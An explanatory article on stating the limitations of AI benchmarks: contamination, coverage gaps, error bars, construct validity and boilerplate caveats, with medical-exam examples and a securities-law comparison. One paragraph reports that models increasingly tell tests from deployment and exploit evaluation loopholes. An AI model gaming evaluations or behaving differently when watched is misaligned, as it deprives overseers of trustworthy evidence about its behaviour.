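# Stating the Limitations of AI Benchmarks: Coverage, Threat Models and Contamination

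## What a benchmark score claims and what a limitation statement is

A benchmark is a fixed set of items, each a single question or task, with a rule for scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. Most recent benchmarks test large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The construct is the ability or behaviour that a benchmark is meant to measure. The harness is the software, prompts and tools that an evaluator uses to run a model on the items.

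Suppose a benchmark consists of 500 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Each question describes a patient and offers four answers. The harness gives the model the questions and extracts the chosen letter from each reply, and the model earns a point when that letter matches the key. The construct is something like medical competence, which nobody can observe directly, so the questions stand in for it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes benchmarks in much the same way, with a task and a metric together representing a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

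Suppose a model answers 450 of the 500 medical questions correctly. A reader can take at least three claims from its score of 90%. The narrowest is that the model got 90% of these questions right. A wider one is that it would do about as well on similar questions. The widest, and the one people usually care about, is that the model has the ability in real use, so that a patient who consulted it would get good advice. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if these were the capability itself.

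The 450 correct answers do not support the wider claims on their own, because each step from the answers to a wider claim needs an assumption. In a limitation statement, authors say which claims the score does not support, and whether that is because an assumption fails or because nobody has tested it.

This way of thinking comes from educational testing. The measurement theorist Michael Kane argued that people who use a test score make at minimum a scoring inference, a generalization inference and an extrapolation inference, as *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) recounts. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, carry the idea over to machine learning and write it as

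*M(F) ∧ A → I*

where *M(F)* is the measured performance of a set of models *F*, *I* is the conclusion somebody wants to draw, and *A* is whatever else has to be true for the conclusion to follow. The more general *I* is, the more *A* has to contain. Authors who want to find the limitations of their benchmark can start by writing out *A*.

### From these questions to similar questions

Even the claim about these 500 questions assumes that the answer key is right and that the harness gives the model a fair chance to show what it would answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues had reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the evaluators had forced the model to answer with a letter from A to D and had suppressed clarifying questions, which is not how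 people use a health chatbot. They ran five newer models on 17 scenarios, once in that exam style and once with messages like those a patient would write. Accuracy was 6.4 points higher with the patient-style messages. In one case, scores were between 0 and 24% with forced choice and 100% with free text. A limitation can therefore mean that a score understates what the model can do, as well as that it overstates it.

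The step to similar questions is partly a matter of statistics. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separate benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of questions like them. The two need different error bars. For the exam, if the 500 questions are independent draws from a large pool, the standard error of the 90% is

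√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.013

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 87% to 93%. A second model that scored 88% on the same questions did worse on this exam, but it may well be no worse on the pool. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the publication, makes the same point with real data: on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy and not in generalized accuracy. Few benchmark authors have given readers the means to tell. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

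Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify inferring expected performance on new items from a score: the items are independent of the model, they are independent samples from one distribution, and there are enough of them. An error bar, such as the interval of 87% to 93%, accounts only for the number of items and assumes the other two conditions hold.

Whether a benchmark's items are a fair sample depends on where they came from. About one in eight of the reviewed benchmarks used only datasets that were readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that contestants sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Even careful attempts to draw new items from the same source can go wrong. A team later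 rebuilt ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, following the original procedure for collecting pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the rebuilt set, which the team attributed to subtle differences in how it had collected the data. The ranking of the models stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which model is better much more firmly than claims about any model's error rate. A limitation statement for ImageNet could include this conclusion.

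Contamination means that information about the answers has reached the model by some route other than the ability the benchmark is meant to test, so the items are no longer independent of the model. Language models learn from vast quantities of web text, and if the 500 exam questions were on the web with their answers, the model may have seen them in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to a student who sits an exam after receiving, in some cases, the complete question set. The student's mark still correctly records which answers were right, but it is a worse guide to how the student would do on the next exam. Adding more questions from the same leaked source would narrow the error bar without correcting the estimate.

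### From the exam to the clinic

Two terms are useful for judging what a benchmark score shows about real use. Construct validity is how well the score serves as evidence about the construct it is meant to measure. External validity is how far a result holds for people, settings and conditions outside the study.

Construct validity is hard to establish because the same correct answers fit several constructs. Reynolds (2026) makes this argument about legal questions in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, and it also applies to the medical exam. The 450 right answers fit "medical competence", "answering questions that supply all the relevant facts" and "recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources" equally well. These descriptions agree on every exam item and differ only when a patient forgets to mention a symptom. Another thousand questions of the same type might not show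 which description is right. Other evidence is therefore needed, but only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), an audit of medical benchmarks, gave a collection of 61,097 licensing-exam questions a zero for correlation with clinical performance because its documentation contained no evidence on this.

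A randomized trial shows how large the gap between benchmark scores and real use can be. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to judge medical scenarios, from a set of ten written by doctors, as though they had met them at home. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Exam scores did not predict this failure. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions (236 questions in all), while the people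 using it scored below 20% on the scenarios. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better with the same participants, but a higher exam score would not be evidence of that.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, broke down this fall of about 61 points by assumption. Accuracy was 95% in the original test, which used descriptions written by doctors. It fell to 83% with descriptions written by patients, then to 64% when a conversation also replaced the single message. They attribute the remaining 30 points, down to 34%, to what people did with the model's advice. They warn that the split between the first two steps depends on their order, and that the figures may not hold elsewhere. As a rough check, the trial's transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations,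 so a good part of the loss came after the model had given a useful answer.

The two gaps have different remedies, which matters when writing a limitation statement. Benchmark developers can recover much of the first 31 points by collecting patients' own descriptions and testing whole conversations. But no set of items can show whether a worried person follows the advice, so developers can only say that they did not measure this, unless they run a study with people.

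Such a study may not complete the argument either. Reynolds points out that the evidence for each step can be sound while the whole argument remains unsupported, because the studies may concern different things. For example, a hospital might have a model's exam score and a good trial of doctors using a product that combines the model with a search tool. The trial may justify using that product, but it doesn't show that the exam score predicts how well the next product will do.

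A model may also be able to tell a test from real use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. When that happens, good behaviour on the benchmark is weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

With safety benchmarks, real use includes people who want the system to fail. A threat model describes the assumed attacker or source of harm: its goal, knowledge, access to the system and number of attempts. Suppose the 500 items were plainly worded requests for help with poisoning someone, and a model refused 98% of them. It might still comply if someone reworded one request a hundred times. If the test used only single, plain requests, the result holds for an attacker who tries once and doesn't disguise the aim.

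### What counts as a limitation

*REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022), a guide that helps machine-learning researchers find and describe the limitations of their own work, defines limitations as "drawbacks in the design or execution of research" that may affect its findings and claims. It distinguishes them from research ethics, which concerns harm to human subjects during the research, and from broader impacts, which are the consequences for society once others act on the findings. If the medical exam had used real case notes without the patients' consent, that would be an ethical problem, but the score could still be accurate. If clinics dismissed nurses because of the score, that would be a broader impact. The complete patient history supplied in every question is a limitation, because it affects what the 90% means.

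Authors often mix limitations with ethical considerations. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) covers permissions and annotator recruitment in its section on ethical considerations, then warns there that written exams reflect only "a narrow slice of medical competence" and that high scores do not mean models outperform doctors. The warning is a good one, but it is also a limitation, and readers looking for the limits of the score may not think to check the ethics section.

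A deliberate choice of scope can be hard to tell from a limitation. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and evaluations of AI agents, and refers readers to other guidance on agents. These exclusions are not a fault, since the document does not claim to cover those topics. But Smith and colleagues count researchers' explicit decisions among the sources of limitations, alongside unavoidable constraints and unforeseen problems. In one of their worked examples, a team chooses to hire crowdworkers to label social-media comments as toxic or not. This choice ties the findings to those workers' view of toxicity, which the platform's users may not share.

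Whether a choice of scope becomes a limitation therefore depends on the claim. Omitting questions about children from the medical exam is a limitation the paper should mention if it calls the exam a test of medical competence, but only a choice of scope if it calls the exam a test of adult medicine.

### How limitation reporting came to machine learning

Some biomedical publications require authors to state limitations in the abstract, but machine learning had no settled practice of stating them. The first steps were forms for describing what researchers release. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with model cards, short documents on what a model is for and how well it performs. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, introduced broader-impact statements, which concern a paper's consequences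 rather than its validity. In its 2021 paper checklist, NeurIPS encouraged authors to describe their limitations and to give them a separate section. As late as 2022, Smith and colleagues knew of no major machine-learning venue that required such a section. Two leading conferences on language processing then made it mandatory, EMNLP in 2022 and ACL in 2023. NIST released the first draft of its official guidance on benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for comment in January 2026.

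## What separates a specific limitation from a boilerplate caveat

A limitations section required by a conference can still be uninformative. Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues report in *BAGELS* (2025) that authors who have to state limitations sometimes use generic or irrelevant terms. They encountered this problem when they compared limitations that language models wrote for published papers with those that authors and reviewers had written. Counting shared words was a poor way to compare them because "bias", "dataset" and "generalizability" appear in the limitations sections of most AI papers, so two sections could share all three words without having a limitation in common.

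A boilerplate caveat is one so general that authors could print it unchanged in almost any benchmark paper. For the 500-question medical exam, an example would be "Data contamination may affect our results." A specific statement about the same problem might read:

> We found 100 of the 500 questions, along with their answers, on public websites. The model got 98% of these right and 88% of the other 400, so its overall score of 90% is probably about two points higher than it would be on new questions. Replacing the 100 questions with unpublished ones would remove this error.

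### Five tests and a substitution

The longer statement gives the affected claim, the cause of the error, its direction and size, and what would remove it. A writer can check a draft for each of these.

The leak affects the claim about new questions. A comparison between two models may still hold if both were trained on the same websites and gained equally from them. "Our results may not generalize" is boilerplate because it doesn't name the people or settings to which the results may not extend. The explanatory article for *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a 2007 reporting guideline, points out that external validity has meaning only for clearly specified conditions.

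Readers who know the cause can work out whether the limitation applies to the model they care about. If the 100 questions went online in March 2025, a model whose training data end in 2024 cannot have learned the answers from those websites during training.

The direction of a bias matters because some errors are worse than others for a given reader. A hospital choosing a model should worry about a score that is too high, whereas in a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the dangerous error is a score that is too low. Under STROBE, authors should discuss "both direction and magnitude of any potential bias". Puhan, Akl and colleagues (2012) argue in *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies* that authors are often in the best position to judge the direction because they ran the study. They also want authors to publish their reasoning so that readers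 can judge for themselves.

*Principles and framework for assessing the risk of bias* (2022), a guide for environmental reviews, advises against uninformed guesses when reviewers cannot estimate the direction or size of a bias. *Assessing risk of bias in toxicological studies* (2025) notes that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard manual for reviews of medical evidence, also discourages predicting the direction without evidence. That evidence may come from other studies. For example, the same article cites a finding that studies at high risk of selection bias reported effects about 30% larger than properly randomized ones. Benchmark authors who have no such evidence can write that they don't know the direction of an error and explain why, which is more useful than not mentioning the direction at all.

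For the size, a bound will do when an estimate is out of reach. The two points in the example come from multiplying the share of leaked questions by the gap in accuracy:

0.2 × (98 − 88) = 2

This assumes that the leaked questions were no easier than the others and that the other 400 had not leaked. Authors who don't want to assume equal difficulty can give the worst case, in which the model would have got every leaked question wrong without the leak and scored 352 out of 500, or 70.4%. Whether an error of two points matters depends on the decision. It makes little difference to a hospital choosing between models that scored 90% and 60%, but it could reverse the choice if the second model scored 89% and had never seen the questions.

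Finally, authors can specify the work that would remove the limitation. Puhan and colleagues suggest describing how one could repeat the study differently. Another team could act on "write 100 new questions to the same syllabus and compare the scores", but "future work should examine contamination" is too vague to act on.

A quicker check is whether another team could paste the sentence into its own benchmark's paper unchanged. "Data contamination may affect our results" would fit a benchmark of chess puzzles or tax law equally well, but the figures of 98% and 88% would be false there. This test catches bad sentences, but a sentence can pass it and still be inadequate. "Our questions come from one licensing board's exams of 2019 to 2023" fits a single benchmark, yet readers have to guess what follows from it. If the treatment guidelines changed in 2024, for example, some of the "right" answers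 are now wrong, and the paper should explain that.

A limitation that many benchmarks share can still be worth reporting. Any multiple-choice exam rewards guessing, for example, but a paper on a 500-question exam with four options per question can make this limitation specific by adding that a model that guessed every time would get about 125 questions right.

### Steps and styles from medical research

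Medical researchers have been complaining about stock limitations for longer than machine-learning researchers have. Ross and Bibler Zaidi (2019), in *Limited by our limitations*, object that papers on medical education often reduce the subject to phrases such as "single institution study" or "small sample size". They ask authors to do four things:

1. Describe the limitation, including whether it arose in the study's design, data collection, analysis or results.
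2. Explain its implication, including how likely it is to have an effect and how large the effect might be.
3. Give alternative approaches and explain why the researchers did not take them.
4. Describe what the researchers did to mitigate the limitation.

Smith and colleagues adapted these steps into questions for machine-learning researchers when they designed REAL ML. The description and the implication largely overlap with the five tests. The alternatives and the mitigation add an account of the researchers' decisions. The medical exam's designers might explain that they chose published questions because thousands of human candidates had already answered them, providing a human pass rate for comparison. They might add that they searched the web for each question and reported the leaked ones separately. Readers can then judge whether the human comparison justified the leak. They also need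 to know what the mitigation missed. For instance, a search for exact wording would not find reworded copies of the other 400 questions.

Authors can follow all four steps and still write mainly to get past the reviewers. *The art of limitations* (Lingard, 2015) distinguishes three styles. In the confessional, the writer asks readers to forgive a flaw. For the medical exam, that might be "Owing to limited resources, we used only public questions." In the dismissal, the writer admits the flaw but denies that it matters: "Some questions were public, but we are confident that the scores reflect medical knowledge." In the reflection, the writer works out what the design leaves uncertain and how this affects people who use the findings: "Because we used public questions, a high score may partly reflect memory, and we would not use it to predict results on next year's exam."

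Lingard explains the styles by what writers expect from peer review. Writers confess because they would rather point out a flaw themselves than have reviewers think they missed it, and they dismiss because reviewers use admitted limitations as grounds for rejection. Lingard recommends only the reflection, while conceding that it takes more space and may expose the paper to reviewers looking for reasons to reject it. Writers sometimes omit limitations they know about. The STROBE article describes a survey in which researchers who had published in *The Lancet* reported important weaknesses that they had left out of their articles.

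A specific limitation can still be written in either of the first two styles, confession and dismissal. A confession can name a real flaw precisely without explaining its consequences. Calling a limitation minor is not always a dismissal, because a writer can give a reason that readers can check instead of just saying "we are confident". Puhan and colleagues approve of how a study of older people's quality of life handled one possible selection bias, that richer people might have been more likely to enter the study. The researchers judged this unlikely because entry depended on access to health care, which did not depend on economic status.

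### Why readers learn little from a caveat that everyone prints

Bayes' rule gives a more exact account of what is wrong with boilerplate. Consider a reader who thinks, before opening a paper, that there is a 30% chance that the benchmark's items leaked. The paper contains the sentence "contamination is possible". How far the reader should change this estimate depends on how often such a sentence appears in papers with a leak and in papers without one:

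*odds of a leak afterwards = odds before × P(caveat | leak) / P(caveat | no leak)*

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If 95% of papers print the caveat whether or not their items leaked, the ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1. The odds stay at 30 to 70, and so the suspicion stays at 30%. (The 95% is only for illustration; a later section covers how common boilerplate really is.)

In a field where authors look for leaks and print the caveat mainly when they find one, it might appear in 80% of papers with leaked items and 10% of papers without. The likelihood ratio would be 8, so seeing the caveat would raise a reader's estimate of the probability that a paper has leaked items from 30% to about 77%. Not seeing it would lower the estimate from 30% to about 9%, because only 20% of papers with leaked items would lack the caveat, compared with 90% of the others.

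The same caveat could be informative in one field and uninformative in another, depending on how routinely authors include it. Each author who adds "contamination is possible" just in case makes it slightly less informative when others use it. An individual author can't fix this by being sincere, because readers can't tell a sincere caveat from a routine one.

An author can report evidence that would be unlikely if there were no problem. In the medical exam, the model scored 10 points higher on the leaked questions than on the others. That gap is about three standard errors, which chance alone would seldom produce if the model were equally good at both groups. The leaked questions might have been easier, so the gap doesn't prove that the model had memorized answers, but it should still raise a reader's estimate of the chance that it had, regardless of what other authors report.

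### Vague warnings in court

American courts have had to decide when a warning is specific enough to count. Investors sometimes sue publicly traded companies whose forecasts turn out wrong. Since 1995, a safe harbor in the U.S. Code (title 15, section 78u-5) has protected companies from liability for many of these forecasts. One way to qualify is to accompany the forecast with "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could make the results differ materially. According to the congressional report on the law, boilerplate would not be enough.

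*Slayton v. American Express*, a 2010 federal appeals court decision, is an example. American Express had lost $182 million on high-yield debt, which includes junk bonds, in the first quarter of 2001. In a report filed on May 15, it forecast substantially lower losses for the rest of the year but warned that "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" could lead to further losses. In July the company announced a loss of $826 million, partly from selling investments to reduce its risk, and investors sued.

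The company argued that it had warned of exactly what went wrong, but the court disagreed. The warning concerned the high-yield sector in general, while the investors alleged that the problem was rising defaults on the bonds behind particular investments the company held. Even if the warning covered the company's own holdings, the court found it close to boilerplate, amounting to "if our portfolio deteriorates, then there will be losses in our portfolio." A benchmark caveat such as "If our items leaked, our scores may be too high" has the same defect.

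The judges also noticed that the warning had not changed since at least January, although executives had received alarming news about the investments in early May. Investors would have read the same warning with or without that news, so it could not help them tell which was the case. A benchmark team that copies its contamination caveat from one release to the next while its questions spread across the web puts its readers in the same position.

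The judges in *Slayton* quoted similar standards from other courts. One court required warnings tailored to the specific forecast, which resembles the test of naming the claim affected. Another faulted a company for failing to disclose "the specific risks and their magnitude". The rules for companies' annual reports are also close to the substitution test. As FindLaw reproduces them, they discourage registrants (companies that file with the regulator) from presenting risks that "could apply generically to any registrant or any offering".

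American Express still won, even though its warning was too vague to protect it. The statute also protects a company if investors cannot show that its executives actually knew the forecast was false or misleading, and the court held that these investors had not shown this, though it called the question close. Benchmark authors face even less of a penalty, since they rarely risk a lawsuit over a caveat. The judges' standard is useful here, but the case gives no reason to expect that a standard alone will change what people write.

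Experience with annual reports supports this. Paul Atkins, who now chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, voted in 2005 to extend risk disclosures to these reports. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalled that he and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on what kept managers awake at night. The risk section is now one of the longest in the average report. In 2020 the SEC required a summary whenever the section ran over fifteen pages, and many companies added the summary without shortening the section. Atkins asks whether the section exists to inform investors or to prepare a defense against lawsuits. Lingard's explanation of the confessional and the dismissal raises much the same question about whether limitations sections exist to inform readers or to defend papers against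 reviewers.

### Objections to specific statements

Generic caveats may still help newcomers. The Bayesian argument assumes that readers already have a sensible estimate of how often items leak. A reader who has never heard of contamination starts with an estimate near zero, and so learns something from "contamination is possible." But the sentence is a poor way to teach them, because "possible" could mean 2% or 60%. The warning also doesn't need to appear in every paper. Atkins has floated the idea of publishing the risks common to most companies once, in a separate document that each company could refer to. Benchmark authors could likewise share one description of common problems that includes how often each occurs.

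Even with a shared document, each paper would still need its own specific statement. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that Norges Bank Investment Management, in the debate over the SEC's plans, argued that when many companies face the same risk, investors benefit most from learning how each company is exposed and what it plans to do. For benchmarks, the shared document could explain contamination, and each paper would report which of its own questions had leaked.

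Precise limitations may also give false comfort, because readers who see three of them may conclude that everything else is fine. In the earlier calculation, the absence of a caveat lowered the suspicion of a leak from 30% to 9%, but only because all the authors had looked for leaks. If half of them never look and print nothing, a missing caveat should lower the suspicion only to about 21%, so a reader who assumes that everyone checks will be too trusting.

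Authors can solve this by stating which checks they made, including those that found nothing, and which they did not make. Vaguer caveats would not solve it, because readers would be back at 30%. "We searched for exact copies of all 500 questions but not for translations" is specific and does not reassure readers about translations. The harder case is an author who knows of a serious problem and names only lesser ones. The judges in *Slayton* wondered whether a company could keep its protection after omitting a major risk it knew about. They called this a "thorny issue", left it undecided and suggested that Congress might give further direction.

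In a long list, by contrast, the limitation that matters may get lost among those that don't. Al Azher and colleagues used a language model to extract the limitations that authors had stated, and got an average of eight per paper. The medical guides seem to disagree about which limitations to report. Ross and Bibler Zaidi want only the most salient ones, while Puhan and colleagues want every one that may have affected the quality of the evidence. But Puhan and colleagues also ask for one sentence in the abstract on the one or two main limitations, so readers can learn these without going through the full list, and they allow an online appendix for details when space is short.

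Estimates of how much each limitation affects the results help decide what goes in the abstract. The leaked questions in the medical exam probably added about two points to the score. The randomized trial of medical chatbots found a gap of about 60 points between the models alone and people using them. If the paper presents the exam as evidence that a model can advise patients, the abstract should mention that no patients took part, and the leak can go in the appendix.

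## Stating coverage gaps

A coverage gap is a part of the construct, or of real use, that no item tests. One example is the absence of patients from the medical exam. The exam writers could probably name a few more gaps from memory, but they would tend to miss those they hadn't thought of when writing the questions. It is safer to map what the benchmark should cover and then count the items in each part of the map.

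### Drawing a coverage map

The map starts with a definition of the construct. "Medical competence" is too loose, because almost any health question could fit it. "Advising adults in English about new symptoms" is narrow enough to sort questions by, and it clearly excludes children, other languages and long-term illness. Bean and colleagues recommend that authors define the construct precisely, acknowledge what the definition excludes and measure any components separately. In their review, 78.2% of papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions concerned contested concepts such as harmlessness. For such concepts, they suggest that authors also state what the construct is not. A definition of reasoning, for example, could state that repeating a memorized answer doesn't count.

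Next, the authors list the parts of the construct and the conditions of real use, such as who is asking, in what language, with what tools and over how many messages. For a safety test, the conditions also include attackers. Records of real use are the best source for this list. If the authors derive it from their own questions, it will include only what the test already covers, and they will find no gaps.

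Then they assign each item to a cell. Suppose the authors of the medical exam want to support claims about a chatbot that advises adults on new symptoms, and they have a sample of requests to such a service. Their map might look like this, with the share of real requests in brackets:

| What the person wants to know | All the facts in one message | Facts emerge in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The likely cause | 300 questions (30%) | 0 questions (15%) |
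| What treatment to use | 170 questions (20%) | 0 questions (10%) |
| How soon to see a doctor | 30 questions (10%) | 0 questions (15%) |

The last step is to report the empty and thin cells. The right-hand column is empty, so the authors could write, "None of our questions involves a conversation, although about 40% of the requests in our sample did." The cell for how soon to see a doctor is thin, with 30 questions, and the authors should report that number too.

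A map can't include every distinction. Adding five languages and four age groups to this one would give it 120 cells, with about four questions in each. Authors have to choose the distinctions most likely to affect performance and state the others as restrictions on the claim. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, did this. It left out benchmarks in non-Latin scripts, because including them would have limited which models could be tested, and multi-turn benchmarks, because they would have taken too much computing. A reader who works on Arabic chatbots therefore knows that the findings may not carry over. For the medical exam, it would be enough to write "We tested only English" and add that a clinic whose patients write in Polish should not rely on the score.

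### How much an untested share could change the result

A simple bound shows how serious an empty cell is. Let *u* be the share of real use that no item tests, *S* the score on the tested part and *X* the unknown performance on the untested part. Overall performance is the weighted average

*P* = (1 − *u*)*S* + *uX*

Nobody knows *X*, but it can't be below 0 or above 1. Putting in these two values gives

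(1 − *u*)*S* ≤ *P* ≤ (1 − *u*)*S* + *u*

For the exam, *S* is 90% and *u* is 40%. A chatbot with this score could give good answers to as few as 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the requests it receives (the lower limit) or as many as 54% + 40% = 94% (the upper limit).

The width of this range is *u* whatever the score, so even a model with a perfect score would have a range of 60% to 100%. The range also assumes that *S* holds for the tested part of real use, which may be false if questions leaked, and that the authors know *u*. If they know only that *u* lies between 30% and 50%, the range widens to between 45% and 95%.

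The best way to narrow the range is to test a sample from the empty cells. Suppose the model gives good advice in 70 of 100 conversations sampled from those cells in the same proportions as real use. The estimate of overall performance is then 54% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 86%, which narrows the range from 40 points to about eight.

Authors who can't do this may still have evidence about whether conversations are harder or easier for the model than complete messages. If conversations are no easier, *X* is at most 90%, and the upper limit drops from 94% to 90%. The breakdown of the medical chatbot trial by Raman and colleagues supports this assumption, since conversations lowered accuracy there. Authors can also claim only that the model scored 90% on requests with all the facts in one message, which the untested conversations don't affect.

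The same doubt applies to comparisons between models. Suppose a second model scores 80% on the exam. The first model's lead on the tested 60% of use is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points overall, but the untested 40% could add or subtract up to 40 points. The bound guarantees the ranking only if *u* is below about 9%. A reversal as complete as this on the untested use is unlikely, because models that do well on one test of ability tend to do well on others, but authors who rely on this should show that it holds for their benchmark.

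### Averages that hide weak groups

Even a cell with plenty of items can amount to a gap if the authors publish only the overall average. Suppose the model answered 279 of the 300 questions about causes correctly, 156 of the 170 about treatment, and 15 of the 30 about how soon to see a doctor. Its overall score would be 450 out of 500, or 90%, which hides the fact that it got half of the urgency questions wrong.

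The exam also underweights urgency, which makes up 6% of the questions but a sixth of the real requests that the exam covers. Weighting the three results by real use lowers the score from 90% to about 85%, and the bounds on overall performance to 51% and 91%.

Authors should therefore report the number of items, the score and an error bar for each group. With 15 right out of 30, the 95% interval for urgency runs from about 33% to 67%, which is wide but still enough to show that the model is worse at urgency than at the rest. For a group with five questions, authors should usually say that they can't tell whether the model does better or worse. "We found no difference between men and women" is misleading if the exam had too few questions about women to detect one. Authors should also choose the groups before they see the results, because among twenty groups, one or two may look weak by chance.

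Benchmark authors can't anticipate every grouping that readers will want. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score, so that others can calculate results for their own groups. A hospital for older people could then pick out the questions about patients over 75. OpenEval, an archive that accompanies the paper, holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. Publishing the items makes contamination more likely, so benchmark authors may prefer to release only the scores and a category for each item, which is enough for many of these calculations.

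### What benchmark papers leave out

The review by Bean and colleagues indicates how common coverage gaps are. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 and answered 21 questions about each. Their answers involved some judgment. When two of them reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

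Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain request. More than a quarter (28.5%) used only constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. Authors can control the difficulty of constructed tasks and know the right answers, but these tasks leave most of the conditions of real use untested. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Authors also seldom chose items in a way that would cover a range of tasks evenly, since only 17.1% drew any of them at random from a defined range.

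Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyze errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Error analysis is especially useful for a coverage map. If most of a model's wrong answers concern urgency, the benchmark's developers have found a group of items the model handles poorly, which they may not have thought to look for. Measuring only the intended phenomenon is difficult. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a structured format, and a model may fail such an item because it gets the format wrong. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format separately.

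Bean and colleagues apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its creators attributed the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues would have liked them to rate how much of each skill every problem requires. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but that anyone who claims it also measures "logical reasoning" needs to explain the connection.

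The review covers papers published at academic conferences up to 2024. It leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it can't show whether those have more or fewer gaps.

### Items that test something else

A coverage map relies on its authors' judgment of what each item tests. If that judgment is wrong, a cell that looks full may be empty. Desai and colleagues looked for such errors by running 53 models on their 56 benchmarks and comparing the resulting rankings. They first grouped the benchmarks by the concept that each one's creators had named. Seventeen fell into four groups for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 fell into seven groups for safety concepts such as bias and refusal. Benchmarks of the same concept should rank the models in a similar order (convergence), and benchmarks of different concepts should agree less (discrimination).

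They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They dropped four benchmarks where the best models scored too close to the middling ones, and four where the answer format had distorted the rankings. They examined three of the remaining 48 individually.

BBQ is a benchmark of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so a company could improve its model's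 reasoning, see the BBQ score go up and report that the model is less biased.

DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, was closer to knowledge benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, by 0.14. It gives the model a person's race, gender, age and education, asks whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year, and measures how much the answers differ between groups. Models that did better on knowledge benchmarks tended to do worse here. Desai and colleagues suggest that these models may know more about real income inequalities and use that knowledge in their answers. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, did track excessive refusal, the concept it is meant to measure. It was much closer to other benchmarks of excessive refusal than to any of the three capabilities it was compared with.

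The wider results give less support to the labels. Benchmarks of bias, refusal and safety detection often had correlations near or below zero with others in their own group. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with one another. Desai and colleagues also compared possible reasons for agreement and found that a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

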